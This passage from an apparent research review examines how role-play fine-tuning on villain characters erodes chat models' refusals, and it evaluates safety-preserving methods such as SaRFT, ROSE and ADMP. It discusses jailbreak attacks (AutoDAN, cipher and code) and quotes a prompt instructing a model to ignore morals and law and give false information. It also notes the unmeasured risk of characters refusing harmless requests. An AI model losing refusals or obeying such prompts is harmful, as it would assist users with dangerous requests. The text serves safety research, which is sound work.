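Ordinary role-play fine-tuning can therefore produce a convincing character with little change in what the model represents as true. A model trained to play a villain could lose its refusals in the same shallow way, for instance because its replies no longer begin like refusals. But Sturgeon and colleagues did not test harmful requests, and results about a model's beliefs about physics may not apply to its willingness to help with crime.

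The connection between emergent misalignment and villain role-play is still an inference. Researchers have measured lower refusal rates in models trained on villains, and persona features in models trained on harmful advice or code. Nobody has published a measurement of the toxic-persona feature, or of general malice, in a model trained on RoleBench villains. The necessary tools exist, because Vetter and colleagues used public autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model behind the 95 character copies. Researchers could train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Freddy, Lecter, House and Hawking, see which features become more active, and steer against them. If refusals returned and the model could still imitate Freddy, that would be the first direct evidence for the persona explanation from a model trained on a villain. If the features had barely changed during training, tone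 or generic drift would be the more likely cause.

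## How well safety-trained models play villains

Most stories need an antagonist, but chat models play antagonists worse than heroes when they are only prompted. A developer who wants a convincing blackmailer or tyrant therefore has a reason to train on villain dialogue, even if the model then refuses fewer harmful requests. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Good to be Bad* that this weakness also matters for education and the social sciences, because a model that can't portray bad behaviour can't simulate the full range of human conduct.

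Other reasons for fine-tuning apply to any character. Wang and colleagues note that a prompted model needs the character's background in every prompt, which uses up some of the limited text it can read at once, and that the strongest closed models are expensive to run. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* also lists common faults in long conversations that a dedicated model should avoid, such as muddled formatting, replies that keep getting longer, and repetition.

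### Four levels of morality

Yi and colleagues built a benchmark called Moral RolePlay from CoSER, a large collection of scenes from novels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each character a moral level from 1 to 4 and personality traits from a list of 77. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict in *Les Misérables*, is at Level 1, and Joffrey Baratheon, the sadistic boy king in *Game of Thrones*, is at Level 4. The test set has 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each level.

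The researchers gave each model the character's profile and the scene, told it that it was an expert actor, and did no fine-tuning. A language model then acted as judge. It listed every point where the performance contradicted the character's traits and rated each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The fidelity score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the sum of these deductions, $D_m$ is the largest of them, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with deductions of 3 and 2 over six turns has $D=5$, $D_m=3$ and $T=6$, so the score is $5-2.5-0.3+0.9=3.1$.

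The table shows the average over all the models tested. The leaderboard has 18 entries, and some models appear both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Level | Average fidelity | Change from previous level | Share of full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | 3.21 | – | 23.6% |
| 2. Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 | 46.3% |
| 3. Egoists | 2.71 | −0.43 | 27.5% |
| 4. Villains | 2.62 | −0.09 | 2.6% |

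Each extra point of severity in a character's worst lapse lowers the score by 0.6, so the 0.59-point gap between paragons and villains amounts to roughly one extra point of severity per character. Four extra turns raise the score by the same amount. Yi and colleagues added this bonus because longer performances leave more room for mistakes, but it means that villains who spoke less would score lower than equally well-played heroes. The pattern held, however, whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing it, and step-by-step reasoning didn't help with villains.

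Nearly three quarters of the gap appears between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, who put their own interests first and may manipulate people but aren't necessarily malicious. That drop ranged from 0.24 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode to 0.65 for Qwen3-Max. Both kinds of character are morally ambiguous, but models play good people with serious faults almost as well as they play saints. Malicious characters are only slightly harder for them than egoists.

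The studies of role-play fine-tuning did not separate egoists from other ambiguous characters, so they don't show whether refusals follow the same pattern. The Moral RolePlay data would allow that comparison. About 1,200 villain portrayals remain outside the test set, and the other levels have far more. Researchers could train a separate model for each level, using 1,200 portrayals each time, and count how many harmful requests each model refuses.

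### Deceit and crude aggression

Yi and colleagues calculated an average penalty for each trait, where a higher number means a worse portrayal. Negative traits averaged 3.41, neutral ones 3.23 and positive ones 3.16. Among villains, the negative traits with the highest penalties were hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). They attribute this to a conflict with training that rewards honesty and helpfulness. They also single out manipulative characters, but the penalty for manipulative villains was 3.39, about average for the villain traits they list as most common.

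Other results don't fit that explanation. Loyal villains had a higher penalty (3.74) than deceitful ones, and even loyal paragons had a higher penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33). Loyalty doesn't conflict with safety training, but it may be hard to portray because it depends on a shared history that a short profile leaves out. Characters with similar traits can also have very different penalties. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both labelled malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89.

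When models fail to portray a scheming villain, they often make him openly aggressive instead. In one scene from a fantasy novel, the manipulative queen Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, which had the highest villain score in the study (2.96), wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations and lost 8 points. Claude Opus 4.1 in reasoning mode lost 16 points with a version in which Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he shoves her and threatens to send her back in pieces.

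Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than ordinary aggression. That is possible, but such training would probably make violent threats less likely too. A lack of skill could produce the same failure, because writing a convincing schemer requires keeping track of what the other person knows and wants, which is harder than writing a shouting match.

### Newer models

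In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in five open models, some of them newer than the 2025 models in that study. They used 211 characters that GPT-4o had sorted into moral and immoral, scored multi-character scenes out of 100, and counted a scene as immoral if at least two of its three characters were. Immoral scenes scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest scores for both kinds of scene but also the largest gap (35.60 for immoral scenes against 44.82 for the rest), so better overall role-play didn't remove the problem.

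*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested a game villain instructed to stay menacing and in character, but also to respect a player's safety signals. GPT-5-mini played users whose goals put pressure on these instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Google's newer Gemma 4 31B, more often had the opposite fault, continuing past the player's safety signal in 58% and 62% of conversations respectively.

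The two open models would do better on a score for staying in character, but a game developer is unlikely to want a villain that ignores a distressed player. Haiku's 73% only partly reflects a failure to be villainous, since its lapses were most common when players used game controls to interrupt the scene or stepped outside the story. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how well those play villains.

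### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues show that models known for safety training often play villains badly, but they don't measure how much safety training each model had. Their main example is Anthropic's Claude family, which ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes comparing chatbots. But in the villain ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 10th and Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th.

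The detailed results weaken this argument. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 points lower on villains than on paragons, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast, which has no comparable reputation for caution, scored 0.72 lower. With reasoning, Grok's gap was larger than Claude's (0.75 against 0.67). Across the 18 leaderboard entries, the correlation between villain scores and Arena scores is only about 0.04, which supports the claim that general chat ability doesn't predict villain acting. But Arena doesn't measure safety training, so this correlation provides no evidence about the effects of that training.

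A shortage of villains in the training data might also explain why models play villains slightly worse than egoists, but it doesn't explain why they play egoists much worse than paragons. Only 2.6% of the characters in the full Moral RolePlay dataset are villains, and models may have seen a similarly small share in the fiction they learned from. Egoists, however, make up 27.5% of the dataset, more than paragons do.

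The judge model could also create or hide a gap. If it was trained to prefer kindness, it might treat a villain's cruelty as a mistake and exaggerate the weakness at playing villains, or accept a softened villain as faithful and conceal that weakness. In *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people identified which character was speaking 90.8% of the time and language models did worse, so even a model's basic judgments about characters can be unreliable. The two robustness checks by Yi and colleagues, on the prompt's perspective and on reasoning, don't test the judge. Jun and colleagues did compare their results with human ratings, which showed the same trend.

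Jun and colleagues also provide better evidence about the cause, because they compared two versions of one model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The earlier version was trained on example answers. The later one was then trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the one people prefer. The table shows scores out of 100.

| OLMo 3.1 32B | Moral scenes | Immoral scenes | Gap |
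|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, before DPO | 19.70 | 15.37 | 4.33 |
| Overall, after DPO | 25.42 | 17.79 | 7.63 |
| Character fidelity, before DPO | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| Character fidelity, after DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |

(The paper gives the first gap as 4.53, but its two averages differ by 4.33.) DPO improved the scenes overall but nearly halved character fidelity in the immoral ones. This is good evidence that preference training can make models worse at playing villains. It doesn't show that learning to refuse caused the drop, since people may also prefer answers for being pleasant or helpful. There was already a smaller gap before DPO, though the example answers in the earlier stage may have included refusals.

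To check that morality itself mattered, Jun and colleagues rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones and the reverse. With Qwen3-235B, the first change lowered the score by 22.17 points, but the second raised it by only 3.47. One explanation for the difference is that rewriting makes any profile less coherent. If immorality costs $m$ points, rewriting costs $r$, and the two costs simply add up, then

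$$m+r=22.17,\qquad m-r=3.47,$$

which gives $m\approx12.8$ and $r\approx9.4$. On that assumption, the character's morals still account for more than half of the larger drop.

The models also seem able to play villains better than they normally do. Jun and colleagues developed a method that changes how a model picks its next token, with no further training. The model calculates its token scores twice, once with the full character profile ($z_{\text{full}}$) and once with a version stripped of immoral content ($z_{\text{clean}}$). The method then exaggerates the difference:

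$$\tilde z=z_{\text{full}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{full}}-z_{\text{clean}}).$$

With $\alpha=1$, character fidelity in immoral scenes rose from 6.39 to 14.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 for Mistral-Small. A model that had never learned how villains behave would probably have gained much less. Scores rose as immoral traits became stronger, which also suggests that the judge, GPT-4o, wasn't just rewarding kindness.

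This method might give developers better villains without role-play fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B's immoral scenes, the share of lines that a safety classifier flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.69%, which is still low. But the characters were talking to one another, not to a user asking for harmful help, so researchers would still need to test whether the method lowers refusal rates.

### What word overlap misses

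The fidelity score in Moral RolePlay compares a character's conduct with his profile. Rouge-L, the score used with RoleBench, compares a reply's wording with a reference answer. A short invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a blackmailer's reference line is "I kept your letters, my dear, and tomorrow your husband will read them." Two models produce these replies:

- "I burned your letters, my dear, and your husband will never read them."
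- "Pay me by noon, or he learns everything you wrote."

The first reply keeps the blackmailer's voice but turns him into a protector. The reply and the reference each have 13 words, 11 of which match in order, so its Rouge-L score is $2\times11/(13+13)=0.85$. The second reply is faithful to the character but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0. A competent judge using the Moral RolePlay rubric would rank the second reply higher. With a single deduction of 5, the first reply would score 2.15 over one turn, while the second, with no deductions, would score 5.15.

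Rouge-L's advantages are that it takes little compute, gives the same result every time and has no moral bias. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) reports that Rouge-L can be about as good as judge models at matching human comparisons of role-playing models, and gives Rouge-L's agreement as 72.0%. Recent work such as *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) still reports it alongside a judge's scores. But although Rouge-L can distinguish a skilled model from a clumsy one, it may miss a change in one character's motives.

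RoleBench's questions are also a problem. *RoleCDE* (2026) describes the benchmark as a test of surface-level fidelity that doesn't require characters to make decisions when values conflict. Most of the questions for each character are general, such as how many fruits are in a list, and a softened Hannibal Lecter can answer those exactly as the original would. Replacing Rouge-L with a better judge wouldn't help if the questions never call for villainous behavior.

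A training method could therefore preserve refusals by making villains kinder, without changing the Rouge-L score. This limits what the RAW and SPE scores for SaRFT can show about its villains, and any role-play score for ADMP needs the same scrutiny. To support a claim that a safety measure preserves fidelity, researchers should test the character before and after applying it, using scenes that call for selfishness, deceit or cruelty, and report results for villains and egoists separately from those for heroes. They should also have people check some of the judge's scores. The scenes shouldn't require usable harmful instructions, because a model can play a convincing blackmailer without giving any.

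## SaRFT and the replies it treats as risky

Zhao and colleagues developed SaRFT (Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning) to preserve a model's refusals while it learns a character. It uses the same training data as plain fine-tuning, with no added examples of refusals. SaRFT first flags the replies that look risky for the character, then limits how far training can move the model on those replies. With full-parameter training, it raised the average refusal rate of character models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 72.97% to 87.08%, with about the same role-play score. But limiting the model on randomly chosen replies produced about 70% of that gain, so flagging risky replies accounts for only a minor part of it.

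### Comparing two prompts

A filter for dangerous content would remove little from RoleBench, because most of its replies are harmless. Filters also struggle with harm that depends on context, as Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shape it Up!*. In their example, a filter model marks a request for a script to attack an FBI database as unsafe, but marks the reply that begins to supply the script as safe.

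SaRFT uses the original chat model to assess each training reply. Zhao and colleagues give the model every training question under two system prompts and calculate the probability it assigns to the existing reply under each. The character prompt is the one they also used to test role-play without fine-tuning. The unsafe prompt repeats most of it and adds that the character is "flattering, unhelpful, disrespectful, and dishonest". It also tells the model to answer everything regardless of morals or law, and to feel free to give false information.

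Let $\ell_C$ be the log-probability of a reply with the character prompt, $\ell_U$ with the unsafe prompt, and $\ell_0$ with no prompt. Each reply gets two scores:

$$r_C=\ell_C-\ell_0,\qquad r_U=\ell_U-\ell_0.$$

SaRFT flags a reply if $r_U$ is higher than $r_C$. The table shows two invented replies from Gaston to a question about sorting numbers. In one he boasts good-humouredly, and in the other he sorts the numbers and insults the user for asking.

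| Reply | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_C$ | $\ell_U$ | $r_C$ | $r_U$ | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | −50 | −35 | −39 | 15 | 11 | no |
| Insult | −62 | −41 | −38 | 21 | 24 | yes |

The insult is $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable with the unsafe prompt as with the character prompt. If $\ell_0$ for the insult were −90 instead of −62, the scores would be 49 and 52, and SaRFT would still flag it. The unprompted model always cancels out:

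$$r_U-r_C=(\ell_U-\ell_0)-(\ell_C-\ell_0)=\ell_U-\ell_C.$$

The rule therefore depends only on which of the two prompts makes the reply more probable. A reply gets the same flag whether the difference in favour of the unsafe prompt is 0.01 or 30.

Zhao and colleagues describe their scoring as an implicit reward function, an idea from direct preference optimization. Suppose a developer trains a model $\pi_0$ to earn a reward $r$ while staying close to its original behaviour. If the result is the ideal model $\pi^*$, one can work backwards to the reward:

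$$r(u,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid u)}{\pi_0(a\mid u)}+\beta\log Z(u).$$

Here $u$ is the question, $a$ is the reply, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. SaRFT uses a prompted model as $\pi^*$. The term with $Z(u)$ is the same for every reply to a question, so it cancels when one reward is used to rank two replies. SaRFT instead compares two rewards for the same reply, and each reward has its own $Z(u)$. These need not be equal, so the theory doesn't justify setting the threshold at exactly zero. Rewording the unsafe prompt could move many replies across that threshold.

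### What the flags pick out

Zhao and colleagues give the flagged share for four of their ten characters. The last column assumes about 1,700 training replies for each.

| Character | Flagged share | Approximate number of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gaston | 41.27% | 700 |
| Freddy Krueger | 40.38% | 690 |
| Queen Catherine | 27.23% | 460 |
| Stephen Hawking | 19.67% | 330 |

Only about 200 of the questions for each character are about the character's own story, so at least 500 of Gaston's flagged replies must answer general questions, such as how to sort a list. A flagged reply therefore isn't necessarily harmful in the usual sense.

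According to Zhao and colleagues, SaRFT flags more replies for characters whose models refuse less after plain fine-tuning. The two villains do have larger shares of flagged replies than the two positive characters, but the pattern reverses within each pair. Freddy's model refused much less often than Gaston's, yet Gaston has slightly more flagged replies. Hawking's model refused less often than Queen Catherine's, yet Hawking has fewer flagged replies.

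Zhao and colleagues also read the flagged replies for Gaston and Hawking, who have the highest and lowest shares of flagged replies among the ten characters. Gaston's flagged replies were more abrasive and exaggerated than his others. Hawking's showed fewer signs of his character than the replies SaRFT did not flag. Zhao and colleagues take both findings as evidence that the selection works, but a difference in wording between the prompts could also explain them.

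The character prompt ends with an instruction not to be "verbose or too formal or polite", which the unsafe prompt leaves out. A long, courteous reply may therefore be more probable with the unsafe prompt even if there is nothing unsafe about it. That would fit Hawking's flagged replies, since a reply with few signs of his character presumably sounds much like an ordinary assistant. Rude replies could be flagged because the unsafe prompt includes an instruction to be disrespectful, which would fit Gaston's flagged replies.

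A third prompt could separate the two effects. It would contain the unsafe instructions and also keep the sentence about verbosity and politeness. With $\ell_{U'}$ for a reply's log-probability after this prompt, the difference that decides the flag splits into two parts:

$$\ell_U-\ell_C=\underbrace{(\ell_U-\ell_{U'})}_{\text{missing style sentence}}+\underbrace{(\ell_{U'}-\ell_C)}_{\text{unsafe instructions}}.$$

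If a polite reply scores +3 on the first part and −2 on the second, SaRFT flags it, even though the unsafe instructions make the reply less likely. Researchers could calculate both parts for all of RoleBench without training a model.

Comparing Hannibal Lecter, a courteous murderer, with Shrek, a rude hero, could also show whether SaRFT flags replies for their tone or their morals. If a larger share of Shrek's replies is flagged, SaRFT is mainly detecting rudeness. It could still be useful, because if a rude tone is what weakens refusals, as the tone explanation holds, rude replies are the right ones to penalize whether or not the character is wicked.

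### Training toward the character and back toward the original model

SaRFT keeps the flagged replies in the training data and adds a KL penalty for them. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the original model gives the next word $w$ the probability $p_0(w)$ and the trained model gives it $p_\theta(w)$, the usual form is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_w p_\theta(w)\log\frac{p_\theta(w)}{p_0(w)}.$$

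The penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Developers have long used such penalties to stop reinforcement learning from distorting a model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of a course on learning from human feedback, traces their use in dialogue systems to 2017.

With $D$ for all the training replies, $D_h$ for the flagged ones, and $K_\theta$ for the divergence between the trained and original models on a reply, SaRFT minimizes

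$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{(u,a)\in D}-\log p_\theta(a\mid u)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{(u,a)\in D_h}K_\theta(u,a).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A flagged reply appears in both sums. The first term makes Gaston's insult more probable, but the second keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the original model would hardly ever have written that insult.

Suppose the original model gives a word in the insult a probability of 10%, and training can set this probability freely. Without the penalty, training would push it toward 100%. With $\lambda=0.5$ the total loss is lowest at 68%, and with $\lambda=1$ at 48%. (Swapping the two models in the KL formula changes these figures to 70% and 55%.) The model still learns to talk like Gaston, but less completely on flagged replies than on the rest.

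This is less drastic than deleting the replies, which would remove up to two fifths of a villain's dialogue. But it is not obvious why it should protect refusals, since the flagged questions are mostly innocent and neither term contains a harmful request. The most likely reason is that a penalty on changes to the model's words also restricts changes to its weights. For small changes in the weights, the KL divergence has the same form as the formula Guo and colleagues used for lost refusals, $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$, except that here $F$ describes sensitivity on the flagged replies. If the flagged replies and the model's refusals are sensitive to the same directions in the weights, keeping the replies stable also protects the refusals, though refusals can still drift where the directions differ.

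### Results against plain fine-tuning and other methods

The main results are averages over the ten characters. With full-parameter training, using SaRFT instead of plain fine-tuning raised Llama's refusal rate from 76.40% to 92.50% on AdvBench, from 69.31% to 83.06% on BeaverTails, and from 73.20% to 85.67% on HEx-PHI. On average, plain fine-tuning had lowered the refusal rate by 22.1 points, and SaRFT recovered 14.1 of them. Llama's role-play score was 26.91 with SaRFT and 26.62 with plain fine-tuning. For Gemma, SaRFT raised the average refusal rate from 91.44% to 95.15%, and the role-play score barely changed (28.58 to 28.69).

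Rouge-L scores could fail to show that a villain has been softened, and the RAW half of the score might even rise. If the penalty makes Gaston less abrasive, his answers may come closer to the plain answers that RAW uses as references, even though he is less like Gaston.

Zhao and colleagues compared SaRFT with six other methods, which protect safety in different ways:

- SEAL trains a ranking model that favours safe, high-quality training examples and plays down the others.
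- Bi-Selection looks for risky examples by comparing their gradients with those of known safe and harmful data.
- SafeInstr adds a small number of safety examples to the training set.
- SPPFT freezes the layers of the network that matter most for safety.
- Vaccine adds small disturbances during safety training, so that the model's internal representations become harder to upset.
- SafeLoRA projects some of the changes made by LoRA onto directions in the weights that it associates with safety.

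SaRFT does not need extra safety data, but SEAL, Bi-Selection and SafeInstr do. The table shows role-play scores and average refusal rates under LoRA for all of these methods except Bi-Selection, which Zhao and colleagues used only in a later test.

| Method | Llama role-play | Llama refusals | Qwen role-play | Qwen refusals | Gemma role-play | Gemma refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.50 | 95.06% | 18.84 | 94.31% | 19.91 | 98.10% |
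| Plain fine-tuning | 27.62 | 83.32% | 26.58 | 82.96% | 29.44 | 85.69% |
| SPPFT | 26.99 | 82.22% | 25.99 | 82.26% | 29.42 | 86.26% |
| SafeLoRA | 26.74 | 84.93% | 26.44 | 85.08% | 29.54 | 88.99% |
| SafeInstr | 27.35 | 86.64% | 26.38 | 80.91% | 29.49 | 84.87% |
| Vaccine | 23.11 | 92.81% | 22.01 | 91.65% | 19.60 | 91.38% |
| SEAL | 24.21 | 93.76% | 25.05 | 91.12% | 26.25 | 97.28% |
| SaRFT | 26.38 | 93.55% | 25.47 | 92.93% | 28.01 | 96.98% |

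The two Llama figures for Vaccine are recalculated, because the averages printed in the paper (20.89 for role-play and 83.36% for refusals) don't match the separate scores in the same row. The role-play scores, 26.16 for RAW and 20.05 for SPE, average 23.11, and the three refusal rates (96.37%, 87.43% and 94.63%) average 92.81%. The corrected refusal rate makes Vaccine look far safer, almost level with SaRFT, but its role-play score is still poor, only 1.6 points above the original model's.

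Under LoRA, SEAL does about as well as SaRFT on refusals, slightly better on Llama and Gemma and slightly worse on Qwen. SaRFT is better at role-play, beating SEAL by 2.2 points on Llama, 0.4 on Qwen and 1.8 on Gemma. But its role-play scores under LoRA are still 1.1 to 1.4 points below those of plain fine-tuning, which on Llama is a fifth of the gain from character training. In return, its refusal rates stay within about 1.5 points of the original models'.

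The jailbreak results favour SaRFT more strongly, but part of its advantage is doubtful. Under LoRA, the Llama models trained with SaRFT refused an average of 80.08% of requests across five attacks, compared with 64.82% for those trained with SEAL. About nine tenths of that gap comes from the two attacks that hide the request in a cipher or in computer code. On the code attack, SaRFT's models refused 56.7% of requests, nearly twice the original model's 29%, but this may again be because they had lost the ability to read the requests. On the other three attacks, SaRFT averaged 92.2%, SEAL 89.8% and plain fine-tuning 81.2%.

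Jailbreaks remain a serious problem with full-parameter training. SaRFT raised Llama's refusal rate against AutoDAN from 29.9% to 48.2%, but the original model had refused all of these requests. A developer who used SaRFT would still need other protection against users who try to jailbreak the character model.

Zhao and colleagues give the other methods too little credit in their printed examples. They say that the competing models, playing Hawking, failed to reject a question about making bullets for a home-printed gun. The SEAL and SafeInstr models did give steps, but the SPPFT model replied that as a physicist it knew nothing about firearms, warned that making some of them is illegal, and suggested a legal expert. That reply gives the user no help, and it sounds more like Hawking than SaRFT's impersonal refusal does. When asked about giving bleach to one's mother, one of the competing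 Gaston models also warned that it would be dangerous.

### Changing the model's words as it writes

Developers can also adjust a model's choice of words as it writes, without further training. ROSE (Reverse Prompt Contrastive Decoding) calculates the probabilities of the next token twice, once with the normal prompt and once with a reverse prompt that asks for unsafe output. It then suppresses the tokens that the reverse prompt makes more likely. This roughly doubles the computation for every reply. SaRFT uses a similar contrast between prompts, but only once, to choose training replies.

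Zhao and colleagues applied ROSE to the Llama character models after plain full-parameter fine-tuning.

| Llama, full-parameter training | Role-play | Refusals | Jailbreak refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.50 | 95.06% | 78.80% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.62 | 72.97% | 46.10% |
| Plain fine-tuning with ROSE | 23.67 | 94.48% | 72.18% |
| SaRFT | 26.91 | 87.08% | 62.48% |

ROSE restored almost all of the lost refusals but kept only about 42% of the gain in role-play (Zhao and colleagues say about 50%). It is a better choice than SaRFT for a developer who cares most about refusals. Its lead on jailbreaks again comes from the cipher and code attacks. On the other three attacks, ROSE and SaRFT both averaged about 65%.

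They also tested Self-CD, which reached a refusal rate of only 77.53%. This is expected, because Self-CD is meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that contain alarming words. None of the benchmarks in the paper measures such false refusals, so it is unclear whether SaRFT or ROSE makes characters refuse too much. For example, a villain who refused harmless questions about a murder mystery would annoy players.

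### Penalizing replies chosen at random

To test how much the flags matter, Zhao and colleagues kept the KL penalty but changed which replies it applied to. They used Llama with full-parameter training and penalized the same share of replies each time. They chose the replies at random in one version, only from those SaRFT had not flagged in another, and by the selection methods of SEAL and Bi-Selection in two more.

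| Replies under the penalty | Role-play | Refusals | Share of SaRFT's gain in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 26.62 | 72.97% | 0% |
| Random | 25.64 | 82.86% | 70% |
| Only unflagged | 25.81 | 82.26% | 66% |
| Chosen by SEAL | 26.54 | 81.22% | 58% |
| Chosen by Bi-Selection | 26.41 | 82.33% | 66% |
| Flagged by SaRFT | 26.91 | 87.08% | 100% |

SaRFT scores 4 to 6 points higher than the other versions, a difference that Zhao and colleagues emphasize as proof that the flags identify risky replies. But the gain that all versions share is larger. Even penalizing replies that SaRFT classifies as harmless produces two thirds of the improvement. This is expected if much of the safety loss comes from generic drift, since penalizing almost any reply keeps the weights closer to where they started.

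Gentler training might then work about as well as a random penalty. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) found that poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of training steps often cause the safety problems that people blame on fine-tuning itself. Zhao and colleagues trained every method with the same settings, which is fair in one sense but doesn't show how plain fine-tuning would do with settings chosen for safety. A useful test would be to lower the learning rate until plain fine-tuning reached SaRFT's refusal rate, and then compare the role-play scores.

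SaRFT's flags help more with role-play and jailbreak resistance. A random penalty lowered the role-play score by about one point, while SaRFT's penalty did not lower it. Hawking's flagged replies may explain part of this, because penalizing replies that show little of his character still lets the model learn the rest of the portrayal.

On jailbreaks, the random version averaged 48.4% and the unflagged version 51.4%, compared with 62.5% for SaRFT. (The paper gives 46.42% and 49.38% for the first two, but the five separate scores average two points higher.) A random penalty gained only about 2 points over plain fine-tuning, while SaRFT gained 16. This is the best evidence that the choice of replies matters. Oddly, the unflagged version did better than the random one, which must have included some flagged replies. Differences of a few points between these versions may be due to chance.

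### A different penalty for each character

The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, varied by character. The preprint's appendix lists 60 values, one for each combination of ten characters, three models and two training methods. They run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and half are 0. Setting $\lambda=0$ removes the penalty and turns SaRFT into plain fine-tuning, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss removing it.

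| Label | Characters | Settings with $\lambda=0$ | Average $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Freddy Krueger, Gaston, Deadpool, Frank-N-Furter | 3 of 24 | 0.59 |
| Positive | Hawking, Queen Catherine, Caesar, D'Artagnan | 16 of 24 | 0.15 |
| Complex | Stifler, Jack | 11 of 12 | 0.08 |

Freddy is the only character with a penalty in all six settings, and Jack has none in any. SaRFT thus adapts to the character both by flagging more of a villain's replies and by penalizing them more heavily. A fixed rule determines which replies are flagged, but the choice of the penalty weight $\lambda$ may matter more. For Llama with full-parameter training, $\lambda$ is 0 for Hawking, Jack, Caesar and Deadpool. Hawking's flagged replies would then have no effect on his model, and the whole improvement would have to come from the other six characters, at an average of 23.5 points each.

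Stifler, the most clearly ambiguous of the ten characters, has a $\lambda$ of 1 for Llama with full-parameter training, the highest value in the table, and 0 everywhere else. The zeros might mean that his models kept most of their refusals without help, but they are weak evidence about the effect of his morals, which alone can't explain both the zeros and the 1.

The bullet example also fits badly with a $\lambda$ of exactly 0. If Hawking's $\lambda$ was 0 for Llama with full-parameter training, his plain model and his SaRFT model should differ only by chance, but in the example the plain model suggests materials and the SaRFT model refuses. The example leaves out SafeLoRA, which works only with LoRA. This suggests that the models had full-parameter training, but the example could still come from a LoRA run, where Hawking's $\lambda$ was 0.25. The zeros could also be misprints or very small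 values rounded to 0.

The appendix lists the values of $\lambda$ but gives no rule for choosing them. They vary irregularly (Stifler's is 1 in one setting and 0 in five others), which suggests that Zhao and colleagues tried several values for each model and kept the one that worked best. This is normal practice if they chose using separate test questions. If they used the same benchmarks that the paper reports, SaRFT's scores look better than they should, because each average combines ten results selected this way. The version with random replies may also have done worse than it could have if it used values of $\lambda$ chosen for SaRFT's flags.

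Two experiments would settle most of this. The first would use the same $\lambda$ for every character, so that only the flags could vary between characters. The second would choose $\lambda$ using half of the harmful requests and measure refusals on the rest. Other researchers could run both, because the paper uses RoleBench and open models.

A developer with a new character would face the same choice without a rule to follow. Trying all five values means training five models and testing each for refusals and role-play. This takes little compute for the models in the paper, which have at most 9 billion parameters, but much more for a model with 72 billion, a size Zhao and colleagues say they did not test. It is also not known whether a larger model would need a stronger or a weaker penalty, or whether the two prompts would flag the same replies.

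## ADMP and replies that state their own safety target

ADMP (Adaptive Dynamic Multi-Preference generation), developed by Tang and colleagues, trains a model to write two scores before each reply, one for role-play and one for safety, and then a reply that matches them. SaRFT instead limits how closely the model learns certain replies. A second stage of ADMP adds new villain replies that a scoring model rates as safe. With both stages, LLaMA-3-8B scored higher on role-play and safety than it did with plain fine-tuning, while Mistral-Nemo-12B scored higher on safety but lower on role-play. Tang and colleagues measured safety with multiple-choice questions and did not test whether ADMP preserves refusals.

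### Two scores in front of every reply

ADMP adapts a method from *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Both methods use reward models, which score replies. A developer trains a reward model on pairs of replies to the same question $u$, where people preferred one reply, $a^+$, to the other, $a^-$. Training minimizes

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(u,a^+)-r(u,a^-)\right)}},$$

which pushes the score $r$ of the preferred reply above the score of the other. A gap of 3 points means the reward model gives a 95% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring reply. A single score means little by itself, because adding 10 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged.

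To score safety, Tang and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 large, a 2019 OpenAI model, trained on human judgments of harmlessness published by Anthropic. Its model card, *gpt2 large harmless reward model* by Ray2333, reports 73.7% accuracy on test data, compared with 50% for guessing between two replies. To score role-play, they trained a small Qwen model on RoleBench and reached 79.9%. Both scorers receive the question and the reply, but only the role-play scorer also receives the character's description.

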